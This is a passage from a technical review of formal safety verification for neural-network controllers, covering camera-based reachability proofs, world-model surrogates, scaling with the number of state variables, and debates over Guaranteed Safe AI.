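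The procedure bounds the command first and then updates the state, so it discards the information about which command belongs to which state. Suppose a variable x lies between 0 and 1, the controller outputs −x/2, and the next value is x plus that output. The true next value, x/2, lies between 0 and 0.5. A calculation that keeps only the two ranges must allow x = 0 with the command −0.5, and x = 1 with the command 0, so its next range is −0.5 to 1. After another step the computed range grows to −1 to 1.25, which makes the system look unstable, although it is stable and its true range has shrunk to between 0 and 0.25.

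This error enters at every step, so it matters how often the controller acts. The taxiing study assumed one steering update per second. More frequent updates usually improve control, but in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) point out that higher update rates shrink the region that existing methods can verify, because the same period contains more steps. Their own method replaces the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin, which lets them analyse a controller that acts continuously. They tested it on the same two-variable aircraft, and the available verifiers had difficulty checking the error margins.

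Cai and colleagues reduced the error itself. They put the surrogate, the controller and the equations of motion into one network, so the verifier bounds the next state directly. In the example above, it would find the range from 0 to 0.5. They also chained several steps together before computing bounds. On the taxiing problem, the older method's set of reachable states was 175 per cent larger than theirs. On the braking car with colour frames, which have 24 times as many pixel values as the taxiing images, the older method could not prove any state safe.

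### Every cell decided

In the braking problem, Cai and colleagues' method did not decide 3,868 of the 10,000 cells for grey frames at 20 commands per second. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) decided all of them in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, using the same surrogate. The controller consists of a network that uses the frame to estimate distance and a braking policy that Cai and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning.

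Each cell covers 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. Akinwande and colleagues treat it as follows:

1. Simulate 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latent values. If a car hits the obstacle, mark the cell as falsified, even if other states in it are safe.
2. Otherwise compute a box of possible states step by step. The cell passes if the car has certainly stopped before it could have reached the obstacle.
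3. If the boxes are too loose, adjust the lines that bound each neuron and split the cell into smaller ones.
4. If that fails, bound several steps at once, as Cai and colleagues do.
5. For what remains, carry the boxes forward to an intermediate step, then calculate backwards from the collision to show that no state in the box can still reach it.

In this model, a car slows by 2.53 metres per second every second even without braking. From the highest speed, 30 metres per second, it stops within 11.9 seconds. The proof's 238 steps therefore cover every approach to its end, so the finite horizon does not weaken the guarantee.

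| | Cai and colleagues, grey | Akinwande and colleagues, grey | Akinwande and colleagues, colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells verified | 2,669 | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Cells falsified | 3,463 | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Cells unresolved | 3,868 | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 374 | 1,043 | 550 |

At full braking the model car decelerates at 7.93 metres per second squared, so about 3,300 cells contain at least one state from which even full braking ends in a collision. No controller could therefore be verified on more than about 6,700 cells. The 6,536 cells verified in the grey result are almost 98 per cent of that maximum.

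Better methods account for much of the progress. Akinwande and colleagues took less than 10 GPU-hours to verify the 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had verified. Cai and colleagues reported 374 GPU-hours for their whole attempt, on hardware they didn't specify. Akinwande and colleagues verified 3,774 cells with the backward calculation and only three by bounding several steps at once, and they don't yet know why the second method helped so little. More than 80 per cent of the cells took 160 GPU-hours in total, and the remaining, harder cells took about 880.

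For colour frames, verification with Cai and colleagues' GAN did not fit into the memory of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with a world model, a network trained to generate what the controller would observe. The world model has 28,591 parameters, compared with the GAN's 3.86 million, and a single latent variable, the sun's altitude between 0 and 90 degrees. They trained it in about half a minute on frames from CARLA, a driving simulator.

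Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved colour cells. If the last fifth of the cells is as hard as it was for the grey frames, the whole problem would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. Colour frames have three times as many pixel values as grey ones, and deciding four fifths of the cells took about 3.4 times as long. The two runs used different surrogates and distance-estimation networks, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the expectation that the work grows in proportion to the pixel count rather than exponentially.

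Even if computation grows only in proportion to image size, the 3,600 GPU-hours for 32 by 32 colour frames would become about seven million for full high-definition frames, which have about 2,000 times as many values. Engineers can shrink the image before passing it to the controller, as Katz and colleagues did, but the controller then can't use the lost details.

The type of network also matters. The colour controller that Cai and colleagues released estimates distance with attention, a mechanism common in modern vision models that weighs every part of an image against every other part. Verifiers compute only loose bounds on attention, so for the colour result Akinwande and colleagues used a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters. They then gave three versions about 10 GPU-hours each on the same problem.

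| Network that estimates the distance | Parameters | Cells verified | Average error on simulated frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention, released size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

The most accurate network was by far the slowest to verify. This is a problem for camera-based control in general, because the vision models engineers most want to use are much larger than any of these networks.

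The word "verified" also needs qualifying, because Akinwande and colleagues compute the bounds in 32-bit arithmetic and don't claim that the bounds remain sound despite rounding errors in the software library that computes them.

### More than two state variables

The taxiing aircraft's controller took 128 pixel values as input and the colour version of the braking car's took 3,072, but both systems had only two state variables. With 100 cells per axis, four state variables would mean 100 million cells. At about six minutes per cell, the average for the grey version of the braking car, verifying them would take roughly 10 million GPU-hours, which ten thousand GPUs could complete in six weeks. With six state variables, the same GPUs would need about 1,200 years.

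The estimate assumes a uniform grid, and a better choice of cells can improve on it greatly. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), Geng, Li and colleagues tested a method on a problem with four state variables. They used reinforcement learning to train controllers that act on greyscale frames of 96 by 96 pixels. Their surrogate has no latent variables, so it generates exactly one frame for each state. On the cart-pole task, the frame shows the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their velocities. After 800 seconds on an ordinary processor, the method left 8.18 per cent of the starting states undecided.

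However, the proof covered only a small set of starting states, in which the cart's position varied by 0.6, the pole's angle by 0.06 radians and each velocity by 0.4. Covering positions up to 2.4 from the centre, angles up to 12 degrees and velocities up to 2, each in both directions, would take about 5,600 such sets, or 52 days on the same processor. The proof also spans only 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. In a braking task of the same size, with brake strength and basic deceleration as extra variables, 55.55 per cent of the starting states remained undecided.

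Part of the improvement came from choosing which variable to split. Halving a cell along all four variables produces 16 new cells, and this rule left 21.88 per cent of the cart-pole's starting states undecided. Geng and colleagues instead simulate the two halves that a cut along each variable would produce and choose the cut that makes the controller's actions differ most. For example, a rule based only on safety seldom splits the cart's velocity, because velocity hardly affects whether the pole stays up. But velocity changes where the cart appears in later frames, and uncertainty about those frames loosens the bounds on the controller's actions.

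They also found that bounding the surrogate and the controller caused, on average, 67 to 78 per cent of the looseness, depending on the task, and the equations of motion caused the rest. The share from the surrogate and the controller was 36 to 62 per cent when the starting box spanned 1 per cent of each variable's full width, and 83 to 96 per cent when it spanned 10 per cent. So a verifier needs smaller boxes when the controller uses a camera, even though the number of pixels does not enter the exponent. The smaller boxes raise k, the factor in "What faster verifiers buy" by which each additional state variable multiplies the work.

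### What ties the surrogate to the camera

The main objection to all of these proofs is that no theorem connects the surrogate to the real camera. Akinwande and colleagues state this themselves. For the grey frames, they prove that the car stops if its camera delivers the frames that the GAN generates. The proof doesn't cover frames outside that set, which the real camera might produce if the sun shines into the lens or the vehicle ahead has an unusual shape.

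The gap is large at present. The GAN behind the grey result differs from simulated test frames by a root-mean-square error of 0.186, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. According to Akinwande and colleagues, it reproduces the average brightness of the scene but loses its structure. Its four latent variables run from −0.01 to 0.01, a range that does not correspond to any particular weather or lighting. The colour world model has a lower error, 0.118, but it too has been compared only with simulated frames.

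But the equations of motion are also only a model, so the lack of a theorem guaranteeing that a model matches reality can't be a decisive objection to cameras alone. Cameras are harder because much more has to be measured. For the brakes, engineers only need to assume the weakest plausible deceleration, and they know from physics which conditions weaken the brakes. A camera model has to be right about every pixel in every state and condition, and engineers have no comparable theory for choosing which conditions to test.

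In simple scenes, geometry can supply such a theory. Geng and colleagues mention earlier work that uses the geometry of the camera and the scene to bound the possible images. This works well for landing on a runway or keeping to a lane, but poorly in unstructured surroundings.

**Bounding the error in the image.** *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that for every state and environment, some latent value makes the surrogate's frame differ from the real one by at most ε. The verifier then has to consider every frame within ε of a generated one. Under this assumption, it is a theorem that if the car is safe for all of these frames, it is safe with the real camera.

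However, this makes the problem high-dimensional again. Each generated frame is surrounded by a box with as many dimensions as the frame has values, and the proof holds only if the controller behaves well throughout the box. The colour world model's typical error is about 30 times the change per pixel in a typical query at the verifier competition, and the largest error in a frame is at least as big as the typical one. With errors that large, a proof would probably fail for most controllers. Ma and colleagues don't measure ε. They write that in practice the assumption amounts to having enough training data and a sufficiently rich generator.

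They also give up certainty about the starting state, which is the "semi-probabilistic" part. They draw 2,000 starting states at random and, for each one, use a verifier to check safety for all values of the ten latent variables over a fixed number of steps. If V of N starting states pass, then with confidence 1 − δ the share of safe starting states is at least

V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

With N = 2,000 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.036, so the guarantee is only 96.4 per cent even if every sampled state passes. Reaching 99.9 per cent would take about 2.6 million states with this formula, or about 4,600 with a sharper one that applies when no state fails. The guarantee is still worst-case over the latent values, but it is statistical over starting states and rests on an untested assumption about the camera. Ma and colleagues also tried their method on a physical model car in a miniature city,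 after adjusting the surrogate with 400 hand-labelled photographs.

**Bounding the error in what the controller uses.** A controller ignores most of a picture, so a proof can use an imperfect generated frame if the controller reacts to it as it would to the real one. Geng and colleagues therefore penalise their surrogate during training when the two reactions differ. On one task, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, this cut the average difference in the controller's action from 0.248 to 0.018. On the braking task, the simulated trajectories still differed from those with recorded frames by 4.45 per cent of the state range. These figures are averages over test samples, but the proof would need the maximum. The surrogate is also specific to one controller, so it may need retraining when the controller changes.

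In *VISION-SLS* (2026), Leeman, Zhan and colleagues use an approach that needs no generated images. A large pretrained vision network and a small trained one compress each camera frame into a few numbers, and a linear formula predicts those numbers from the state. They measure the prediction error on a set of calibration images and fit a smooth function b(x) that should exceed this error at every state x. The controller then treats the camera as a sensor with a known maximum error. It plans a route together with corrections for deviations, so that the system stays within its limits whatever errors occur up to b(x).

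This is a learned abstraction, and it scales much further than the surrogates do. Leeman and colleagues used colour images of at least 512 by 512 pixels, almost 800,000 values, to control a simulated car with four state variables and a simulated quadrotor with ten. The quadrotor broke no limits in 750 runs. They also steered a humanoid robot with 59 state variables through a backflip, but that controller received joint angles and body position instead of images. The method handles so many variables because it certifies a tube around one planned trajectory instead of a whole region in advance, much as a backup simulation certifies one state.

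The theorem assumes that b(x) is an upper bound on the error, but this holds only statistically. With 50 calibration images, b(x) exceeded the error in 91.4 per cent of 500 test states. With either 500 or 1,500 images, it did so in 99 per cent. The car's plan has 30 steps, so if one error in a hundred breaks the bound and errors at different steps are independent, about a quarter of runs contain at least one such error. Most of these errors do no harm because the tube allows for the worst combination of errors. But the car broke a limit in 1.6 per cent of its runs. The theorem rules out any violation, so at least one of its assumptions must have failed in those runs. Leeman and colleagues say that the bound is most reliable near the calibration data and needs recalibrating for a new environment.

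The world model of Akinwande and colleagues includes the sun's altitude, which doesn't close the gap but makes the claim easier to test. The verified cells hold for any solar altitude between 0 and 90 degrees, so someone can drive the car at dawn and at noon and compare the frames. A condition such as "four latent variables between −0.01 and 0.01" can't be tested this way. The proof is also stricter than necessary, because it allows the sun's altitude to change arbitrarily from one frame to the next.

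Every further condition, such as rain, fog or a dirty lens, adds a latent variable. Bounds over the full range of several such variables may be too loose, and the verifier would then have to split those ranges too, so a realistic list of conditions can bring back the curse of dimensionality. The list can also be incomplete, as when the proof covers every solar altitude but not clouds. Whether the world model renders the included conditions correctly remains a statistical question. Akinwande and colleagues tested it on 2,487 frames, but these came from only 50 simulated approaches, each with a fixed solar altitude, so the effective sample size for lighting is closer to 50.

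### A smaller claim for the camera

For a safety layer like Yun and colleagues', a guaranteed limit on the error of the state estimate is enough. A verifier could use a surrogate to establish this limit for single frames, by showing that the estimate is off by at most e for every state and every latent value. Errors don't build up over time, because the claim involves no time steps. It also involves only the variables that affect the frame. For the braking car, these are the distance and the altitude of the sun. For a drone in a familiar hall, they are its position, its orientation and a few numbers for the lighting. Speeds would have to come from another sensor or from several frames, which adds variables again.

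Only tests on real frames can show that the error limit e also holds for the real camera. If the error stays below e in N independent drives, then with 95 per cent confidence it exceeds e in at most about 3/N of all drives under the same conditions. Showing with the same confidence that this happens in at most one in a million drives therefore takes about three million drives in which the error stays below e.

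## How a decade of results is read, and what would change the reading

Published safety results for learned controllers now cover systems with two to about seventy state variables. The largest and smallest systems rarely have the same kind of guarantee, so it is hard to tell how much proofs have advanced.

### Reported limits

In their review of Lyapunov and barrier methods, Kushwaha and Biron give a practical limit for each family of methods. They cite papers to support most of these limits, and elsewhere they list the systems on which the methods in those papers were tested.

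| Method family | Limit given in the review | Systems in the cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a Lyapunov function on a grid | 6 to 8 variables | Inverted pendulum |
| Counterexample-guided synthesis | 12 variables | No paper cited for the limit |
| Filters with hand-designed barrier functions | 20 to 30 variables | Inverted pendulum, car following |
| Neural certificates | 50 to 100 variables | Pendulum, quadrotor, path-following car, one-legged hopping robot, spacecraft |
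| Separate filters for several agents | 10 to 20 agents | Two patrolling agents |

In counterexample-guided synthesis, a verifier searches for violations, and each one it finds goes into the training data for the next round.

The tested systems are much smaller than the upper limits suggest. An inverted pendulum has two state variables. Car following has more, but even five cars, each with a position, a speed and an acceleration, would have only 15. The quadrotor and the hopping robot have 12 each. None of these comes near 50 variables, and a test with two patrolling agents doesn't show that a method works for ten. Kushwaha and Biron cite some of the papers only as examples, so other work may support the larger figures. Their figure for grids is better supported, since it is close to the six dimensions that Ganai and colleagues found for reachability.

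The figures for learned certificates also conflict. The 2024 spacecraft paper by Udayan Mandal and colleagues uses counterexample-guided synthesis with a formal verifier. Kushwaha and Biron put such methods at 12 variables or fewer, yet they cite this paper for the range of 50 to 100. The usual version of the spacecraft problem, docking in a plane, has four variables.

The other paper behind that range, by Ya-Chien Chang and Sicun Gao (2021), doesn't verify its certificates. Its training loss is a candidate Lyapunov function's average violation of the Lyapunov conditions over sampled states. The method estimates how fast the function changes by comparing its values before and after one time step, so it needs no equations of motion. It aims to satisfy "almost Lyapunov" conditions, which allow violations in regions too small to disturb stability. Sampling can't establish that the violating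 regions are that small, so the method gives no proof, however many variables it handles.

The limit of 20 to 30 variables for barrier filters mostly reflects which barrier functions people can design. The filter solves a small quadratic program for each command, and the state dimension hardly affects that program. But someone first has to supply a valid barrier function, and designing one by hand takes the kind of algebra that worked for the braking car.

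Discrete shields seem to be far ahead, because *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* says current methods can handle environments with billions of states. An absolute shield is computed by treating the environment as an opponent. The algorithm starts with the unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force a move into the set, whatever the agent does, until the set stops growing. The agent can stay safe from every remaining state, and the shield allows only actions that keep it in those states. The computing time is proportional to the size of the graph of states and moves, so a billion states are manageable.

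A billion states correspond to 30 yes-or-no variables, nine variables with ten values each, or four and a half with 100 values each. For physical systems, then, "billions of states" and "six to eight dimensions" are roughly the same limit. In the article's demonstration, one drone on a grid tries to ram another. If the grid had 100 cells, two drones would have 10,000 possible combinations of positions, and five would have ten billion. The article also warns that real applications may need far more states than current methods can handle.

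The largest recent system has no safety proof. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a safety filter for a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The joints and the six ways the whole body can move give 35 positions and 35 velocities, or 70 state variables. One network estimates the worst harm that will follow from a given state and action if the robot then acts as safely as it can. Another corrects the task policy's action when this estimate is too high. In a simulated walking task, the robot reached a safety rate of 99.95 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the reward it earned without the filter.

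Zhang and colleagues describe the harm estimate as a "learned practical safety estimate", not a formal certificate. The estimate contains approximation errors, and training discounts future harm, which can shift it away from the true worst case. If the safety rate counts episodes, one episode in 2,000 fails.

Since 2017, according to Kushwaha and Biron, the field has moved from methods that use a model to methods that don't. So the largest systems have grown partly because researchers stopped asking for a proof. The largest systems controlled with a proof have grown more slowly, and Yun and colleagues' ten-variable quadrotor is among them.

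### Three explanations for the slow growth

One explanation is that the limit is inherent, in which case it makes sense to accept weaker guarantees. The strongest support for this explanation comes from methods that divide the state space into cells. Samari and colleagues write that the complexity of the resulting finite models typically grows exponentially with the number of state variables and controls. If each state variable and control takes ten values, ten state variables and four controls give 100 trillion combinations.

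In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software testing library, calls the weights of AI models "completely intractable to reason about", since even a small model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. He still wants formal verification among the methods used for safety, but he would rather see people spend their time listing specific threats and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

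Methods with weaker guarantees can also help when no safe action exists, an advantage unrelated to dimension. In such states, a filter that picks the nearest safe action has nothing to pick, and a barrier certificate doesn't apply. Zhang and colleagues train their filter to reduce the worst predicted harm for such states. When someone pushes the humanoid hard towards a person, it gives up its balance and falls away from that person. Their work shows what is possible without a proof, but they don't claim that proofs can never reach humanoids, so it isn't an argument that the limit is inherent.

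Even on small systems, giving up the guarantee leads to more constraint violations. On benchmarks used in several papers, such as the pendulum and the cart-pole, Kushwaha and Biron report violation rates of zero or nearly zero for methods that enforce hard constraints, and of 1 to 10 per cent for methods that only adjust the reward.

Others regard the limit as an engineering problem. Kushwaha and Biron's conclusion lists the gaps between theory and deployment, including finding certificates for larger systems and making the filters and tests feasible in the real world, and treats them all as work to do. Proponents of "Guaranteed Safe AI" go further and want to extend formal verification to AI in general. In this family of proposals, set out in a 2024 position paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, a verifier checks an AI system's outputs against a safety specification and a mathematical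 model of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors, concedes that the systems people verify today are simpler than the ones that matter and take a lot of labour to verify, but predicts that AI tools will make it possible to model much more complex systems.

This expectation is more plausible for some rows of the table than for others. Where a method needs an expert to invent a barrier function, an AI system that can invent one removes the bottleneck. Automating the expert's work doesn't help if the bottleneck is the number of grid cells, and the AI system would have to find a different kind of proof.

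A third explanation is that researchers have been verifying finished policies when they should have been verifying actions. Krasowski and colleagues define provably safe reinforcement learning as verifying individual actions, and their survey excludes work that only verifies finished policies. A checker can replace an unsafe action with a fallback, move it to the nearest safe action, or offer the agent only safe actions. It can also use a much simpler model than the full environment, provided that the model covers all of the real system's safety-relevant behavior. Krasowski and colleagues tested only a pendulum and a quadrotor moving in a plane, so their experiments don't show how well this approach scales to higher dimensions. Yun and colleagues use a more ambitious version of the approach, in which the backup policy is learned.

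Changing what is proved can also weaken the guarantee. Krasowski and colleagues note that in practice people often relax the specification to "legal" safety, for example in autonomous driving. An unavoidable collision caused by another driver then doesn't count as a violation. This makes the proof feasible, but passengers may have expected a stronger guarantee.

### How much a model has to know

If the proof concerns actions, the size of the policy network no longer matters, which answers Hatfield-Dodds's objection about billions of parameters. It does not answer his other objection, that a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world.

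In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules that a prover could start from. Even with such rules, he doubts that models and measurements of the starting conditions could be accurate enough for strong guarantees. He expects guarantees over short periods at best.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model may correctly state that a temperature stays below 50 degrees even if nobody can predict the temperature. If the model allows for everything the real system might do, a proof about the model also holds for the real system. The post also suggests verifying only that a simpler, more conservative controller could still recover the system from wherever the advanced controller takes it. This requires looking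 only a few steps ahead, though at least two.

Assuming the worst case keeps a safety proof sound but makes it more conservative. If a car's brakes might deliver only 5 metres per second squared instead of 8, the proof must allow 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second instead of 25. If ten uncertain quantities could each lengthen the stopping distance by 10 per cent and the effects multiplied, the proof would have to allow for 2.6 times the distance. Larger systems usually have more uncertain quantities, so the certified region can shrink as the system grows, even with an infinitely fast verifier.

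The post's example of this difficulty is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation, modelling the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The model was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it had no certified bound on its error. The post suggests a monitor that compares real data with the model and switches to a backup controller when they diverge. That works if the monitor detects the error early enough and the backup controller doesn't depend on the same mistake.

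### Why the trend doesn't settle the matter

A plot of the largest n in each year would be a poor way to decide between the explanations, because its points wouldn't be comparable. Kushwaha and Biron write that a direct quantitative comparison across the papers they reviewed is generally impossible, because the benchmarks, constraints and metrics differ. They recommend that everyone adopt the simulator Safe-Control-Gym, which has a cart-pole and quadrotors that move in one, two or three dimensions. This would make the methods comparable, but the simulator's largest system has 12 state variables, so a plot based on it would level off at 12 even if the methods could handle more.

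Papers also mostly report what worked. Suppose a training recipe produces a verified ten-variable controller in one attempt out of ten. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 41 per cent if five teams each try it once, and 88 per cent if 20 do. The record can therefore rise to ten variables because more people are trying, even if methods have not improved. The number of papers that Kushwaha and Biron cover surged after 2022.

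Even an accurate record of the largest system verified would not show whether progress came from faster computation or from work that grows more slowly with each added variable. Suppose hardware doubles in speed every two years, making it 32 times faster in a decade, and verifiers improve by the factor of 383 that Vertovec and colleagues measured against dReal. The combined speed-up is about 12,000. If each added variable multiplies the work by k = 10, this speed-up allows four more variables, so the record might rise from four to eight. The record could rise by the same amount with no speed-up if better bounds cut k from 26 to 5.1, because 26⁴ and 5.1⁸ are about equal.

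Some readings also confuse the size of the network with the number of state variables. The 138-million-parameter image classifier in the verifier competition doesn't show that anyone can verify a certificate for a ten-variable robot, because each query about the classifier covers only a tiny box of inputs. Hatfield-Dodds's argument has the same problem in the opposite direction. A policy with billions of parameters may be impossible to analyse, but a braking car it controls still has two state variables, and a safety layer can check the policy's actions without examining its weights.

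### Cost on one family of systems

A better test keeps the kind of guarantee fixed and changes only n, as with the chain of pendulums suggested for measuring k. Robot arms would be a more practical family. An arm with N joints has 2N state variables, an angle and an angular velocity for each joint, and the same safety task, such as keeping the whole arm out of a box, works at every size. The joints are strongly coupled because a torque at one accelerates all the others. Strong coupling matters because decomposition can make a weakly coupled family look easy. Industrial arms usually have six or seven joints, so the test would not have to go far beyond its starting sizes to produce a useful result.

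The test has to include systems with enough variables, n, to tell exponential growth from polynomial growth. Suppose the number of regions grows 1,024-fold between two and eight variables. Growth proportional to n⁵ would produce this, and so would growth by a factor of 3.2 per added variable. At 16 variables, there would be 33,000 times as many regions as at two under polynomial growth, and about 11 million times as many under exponential growth. Two measurements therefore do little to distinguish the two patterns, and even a series up to eight variables may not settle the question.

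Experimenters could also vary the coupling, for example by making the outer links of the arm heavier. If k stays small when the links are light but rises quickly when they are heavy, the method works by finding nearly independent parts. If k stays small throughout, the method relies on something more general, which would greatly strengthen the case that the limit is temporary.

Existing results don't provide such a series. Liu and colleagues verified a system with 20 variables, but its oscillators influence one another only weakly and have no controller.

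### How much of the safe set a proof covers

A method can keep its computing time low by proving less, so every result in the series needs a measure of coverage. The natural measure is the share of the largest possible safe set that the proof certifies. For two or three variables, that set can be computed on a grid. In higher dimensions nobody knows it, but one can bound it from outside by finding states from which every controller provably fails. For the braking car, these are the states from which even full braking ends in a collision. States that are neither certified nor provably unsafe remain undecided, and a smaller undecided region means a better result.

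Comparing shares of volume across systems with different numbers of variables n is misleading, but taking the n-th root of each share corrects for this. The coupled oscillators of Liu and colleagues kept about 1/65,000 of the volume of the separate safe sets. With 20 variables, that corresponds to 57 per cent of the range of each variable, which is still a big loss. Results for a series of increasing n would show whether the share per variable settles at some level or keeps falling.

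The best recent results are good in low dimensions, but their quality in higher dimensions is uncertain. On the braking car with grey frames, Akinwande and colleagues came within about 2 per cent of the most that any controller could achieve. For the ten-variable quadrotor, Yun and colleagues have only an estimate from samples. An outer bound could show how many of the states where their backup policy failed are states that no controller could have kept safe.

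### What an unresolved case means

A verifier may fail to prove a state either safe or unsafe for several reasons, so these states need separate attention. The verifier may have run out of time. The controller may be unsafe there, although no search has found a collision. Or the system may be safe, but the chosen certificate may have the wrong shape to prove it. Samari and colleagues stress that failing to find a barrier certificate for a nonlinear system does not show whether the system is safe.

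They describe k-inductive certificates, which can show whether the shape is at fault. In their convention, an ordinary barrier certificate has low values in the initial states and high values in the unsafe ones, and it must never increase along a trajectory. A k-inductive certificate (here k is a number of steps, not the growth per variable) may increase by a limited amount in up to k − 1 steps, as long as its value after any k consecutive steps is no higher than it was before them.

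For example, suppose a system with two variables moves from (x, y) to (2y, x/4) at each step, and the certificate is the larger of |x| and |y|. Starting from (0, 1), the next states are (2, 0) and (0, 0.5), so the certificate goes from 1 to 2 and then to 0.5. It fails the ordinary test because it can double in one step. But any two steps together halve both variables, so the certificate halves too. If the certificate is at most 1 in every starting state, it never exceeds 2, which proves safety if it is above 2 in every unsafe state.

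The same system also has an ordinary certificate, the larger of |x| and 2|y|. It never increases, is at most 2 in the starting states and exceeds 2 in the unsafe ones. Someone who gave up after trying only the larger of |x| and |y| would have blamed the system when the problem was the choice of function. The two-step version requires the verifier to analyse two copies of the controller and the equations of motion in a row, which loosens its bounds.

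A useful paper would report the unresolved share for a fixed amount of computation, then report it again with a different form of certificate. If the share rises with the number of state variables under every form tried, that would suggest the limit does not come from one method alone. In the camera-based proofs, Akinwande and colleagues left nothing unresolved with two state variables and grey frames. With four state variables, Geng and colleagues left 8 to 56 per cent unresolved, depending on the task, even though the starting sets were small.

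### Bounding the error of the model

All of these tests take the equations of motion as given. A different test would require a proved bound on the difference between the model and the real machine, and the curse of dimensionality may be hardest to avoid there. The sampling argument doesn't apply to a verifier that can read a network's weights. A real robot's dynamics can't be read this way, so the model's error can only be measured by sampling unless known physics constrains it further.

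Suppose a robot has ten state variables and four controls, and each measurement bounds the model error at all points within a tenth of every variable's range in either direction. Covering the whole space then takes 5¹⁴, or about six billion, measurements. At 50 measurements a second, this would take almost four years, and the robot would have to visit many undesirable states, such as those just before a crash.

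Physics often supplies much of a system's model in advance. The equations for a rigid robot arm are known except for ten numbers per link, which describe its mass, centre of mass and resistance to rotation. A seven-joint arm has 70 such numbers, which can be estimated from ordinary movements. The number of unknowns grows in proportion to the number of links instead of exponentially. This approach works less well for friction, soft materials and contact with the ground, the effects that make walking robots hard to model.

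A bound on the error would be grounds for optimism if it followed from stated physical assumptions, covered every state in the region and left most of the safe set intact. Current research is less encouraging. Samari and colleagues write that the mismatch between an identified model and the true system "remains difficult to quantify", and that methods for identifying nonlinear systems have notable limitations. Some of the methods they survey use data directly instead of a model, but they must then extend their conclusions from observed to unobserved behaviour. If they do this using only a Lipschitz constant, the same counting argument applies.

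Simulating from the current state reduces the problem, because the model then has to be right only near the path it predicts. The humanoid could be used to test how much this helps. Zhang and colleagues train a backup network that chooses the action with the least predicted harm. Before each command, a computer could simulate this network in a deliberately pessimistic model of the robot and check whether the robot ends in a safe resting state, such as lying still on the floor away from the person. With 70 variables and 100 steps, calculating how the path shifts takes about 34 million multiplications, which is feasible.

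The useful measurement would be how often the check succeeds in ordinary situations. A high success rate would be strong evidence that people had been certifying the wrong object. If the check almost always failed because the pessimistic model allowed the feet to slip in too many ways, the obstacle would be the model. So far, the humanoid has a simulated safety rate and demonstrations on a real robot, but no safety proof for any state.

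### Images with many varying factors

For camera-based controllers, the corresponding experiment keeps the number of state variables at two and adds environmental factors. Researchers could start with the height of the sun, then add its direction, rain, fog, dirt on the lens, and the colour and shape of the vehicle ahead. Each factor should cover its full realistic range, and researchers would record the computing time and the unresolved share after adding each one.

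Factors that the verifier never has to split add little work, but splitting each of eight factors into ten pieces multiplies the work by 100 million. Nobody can predict from theory how much splitting will be needed, because it depends on how the controller responds to changes in each factor. A controller that ignores the colour of the vehicle ahead would need no splitting for colour, so training controllers to ignore such factors might be the easiest way to improve the result.

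The latest proofs are at the start of this scale. The colour model of Akinwande and colleagues varies only the sun's altitude. Ma and colleagues allow ten latent variables, but they check sampled starting states instead of a whole region. Their variables are also unnamed, so they can't be compared with real weather. A convincing demonstration would cover a full region of states, vary several named factors and include a tested error bound for the image model.

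### What would support a lasting limit

One successful proof for a seven-joint arm that covers most of its safe set would strongly support the view that the limit is temporary. A single experiment can't show that the limit is fundamental, because a proof that fails with one method might succeed with the next. Showing that would take theorems about systems like those people build. Clark's hardness proof, for example, uses a machine whose controls do nothing, so an engineer can reasonably dismiss it.

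A more relevant hardness theorem already exists for robot arms. John Reif proved in 1979 that deciding whether an object made of many linked parts can move from one position to another among fixed obstacles is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, contains all of NP. Proving that an arm can never reach a forbidden position is equally hard in the worst case.

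Reif's theorem concerns real mechanisms, but its hard cases need a growing number of parts and obstacles arranged so that the motion imitates a computer. The difficulty also depends on what one wants to prove. A slow arm can avoid a forbidden position by stopping, and verifying that it can stop is easy, even when it is very hard to decide whether some sequence of commands would take it there. To support a lasting limit, a theorem would have to apply to fast systems that can't simply stop, such as aircraft, and to ordinary surroundings.

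To show that the restriction is fundamental, a hardness result would also have to hold for systems that are safe by a comfortable margin. Froese and colleagues showed that even approximating a ReLU network's largest output within a constant factor is NP-hard, so a comfortable margin does not guarantee an easy proof for ReLU networks in general. No work covered here shows comparable hardness for the closed loop of a trained controller and a physical machine with such a margin.

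A theorem showing hardness on average would be even stronger evidence that the restriction is fundamental. It would show that every fast, sound verifier must answer "unknown" for a large share of the networks that ordinary training produces. Soltanalian's result points in this direction, since it shows that hard cases remain when random noise is added to the weights. But that result lets an adversary choose the network before the noise is added, whereas ordinary training doesn't select networks for being hard to verify. Any theorem about average hardness would also rest on unproved assumptions, as the existing hardness results for verifiers do.

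Experiments can add to the case if they repeat the same series of tests for years. If successive generations of verifiers ran on the same robot arms, and the time for each arm fell while k stayed the same, the results would match the pattern that Weekly and Bayen describe for grids, where only the constants change. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that the verifier competition reuses can't provide this evidence because they all have five inputs, so their verification times can't show how the work grows with the number of inputs.
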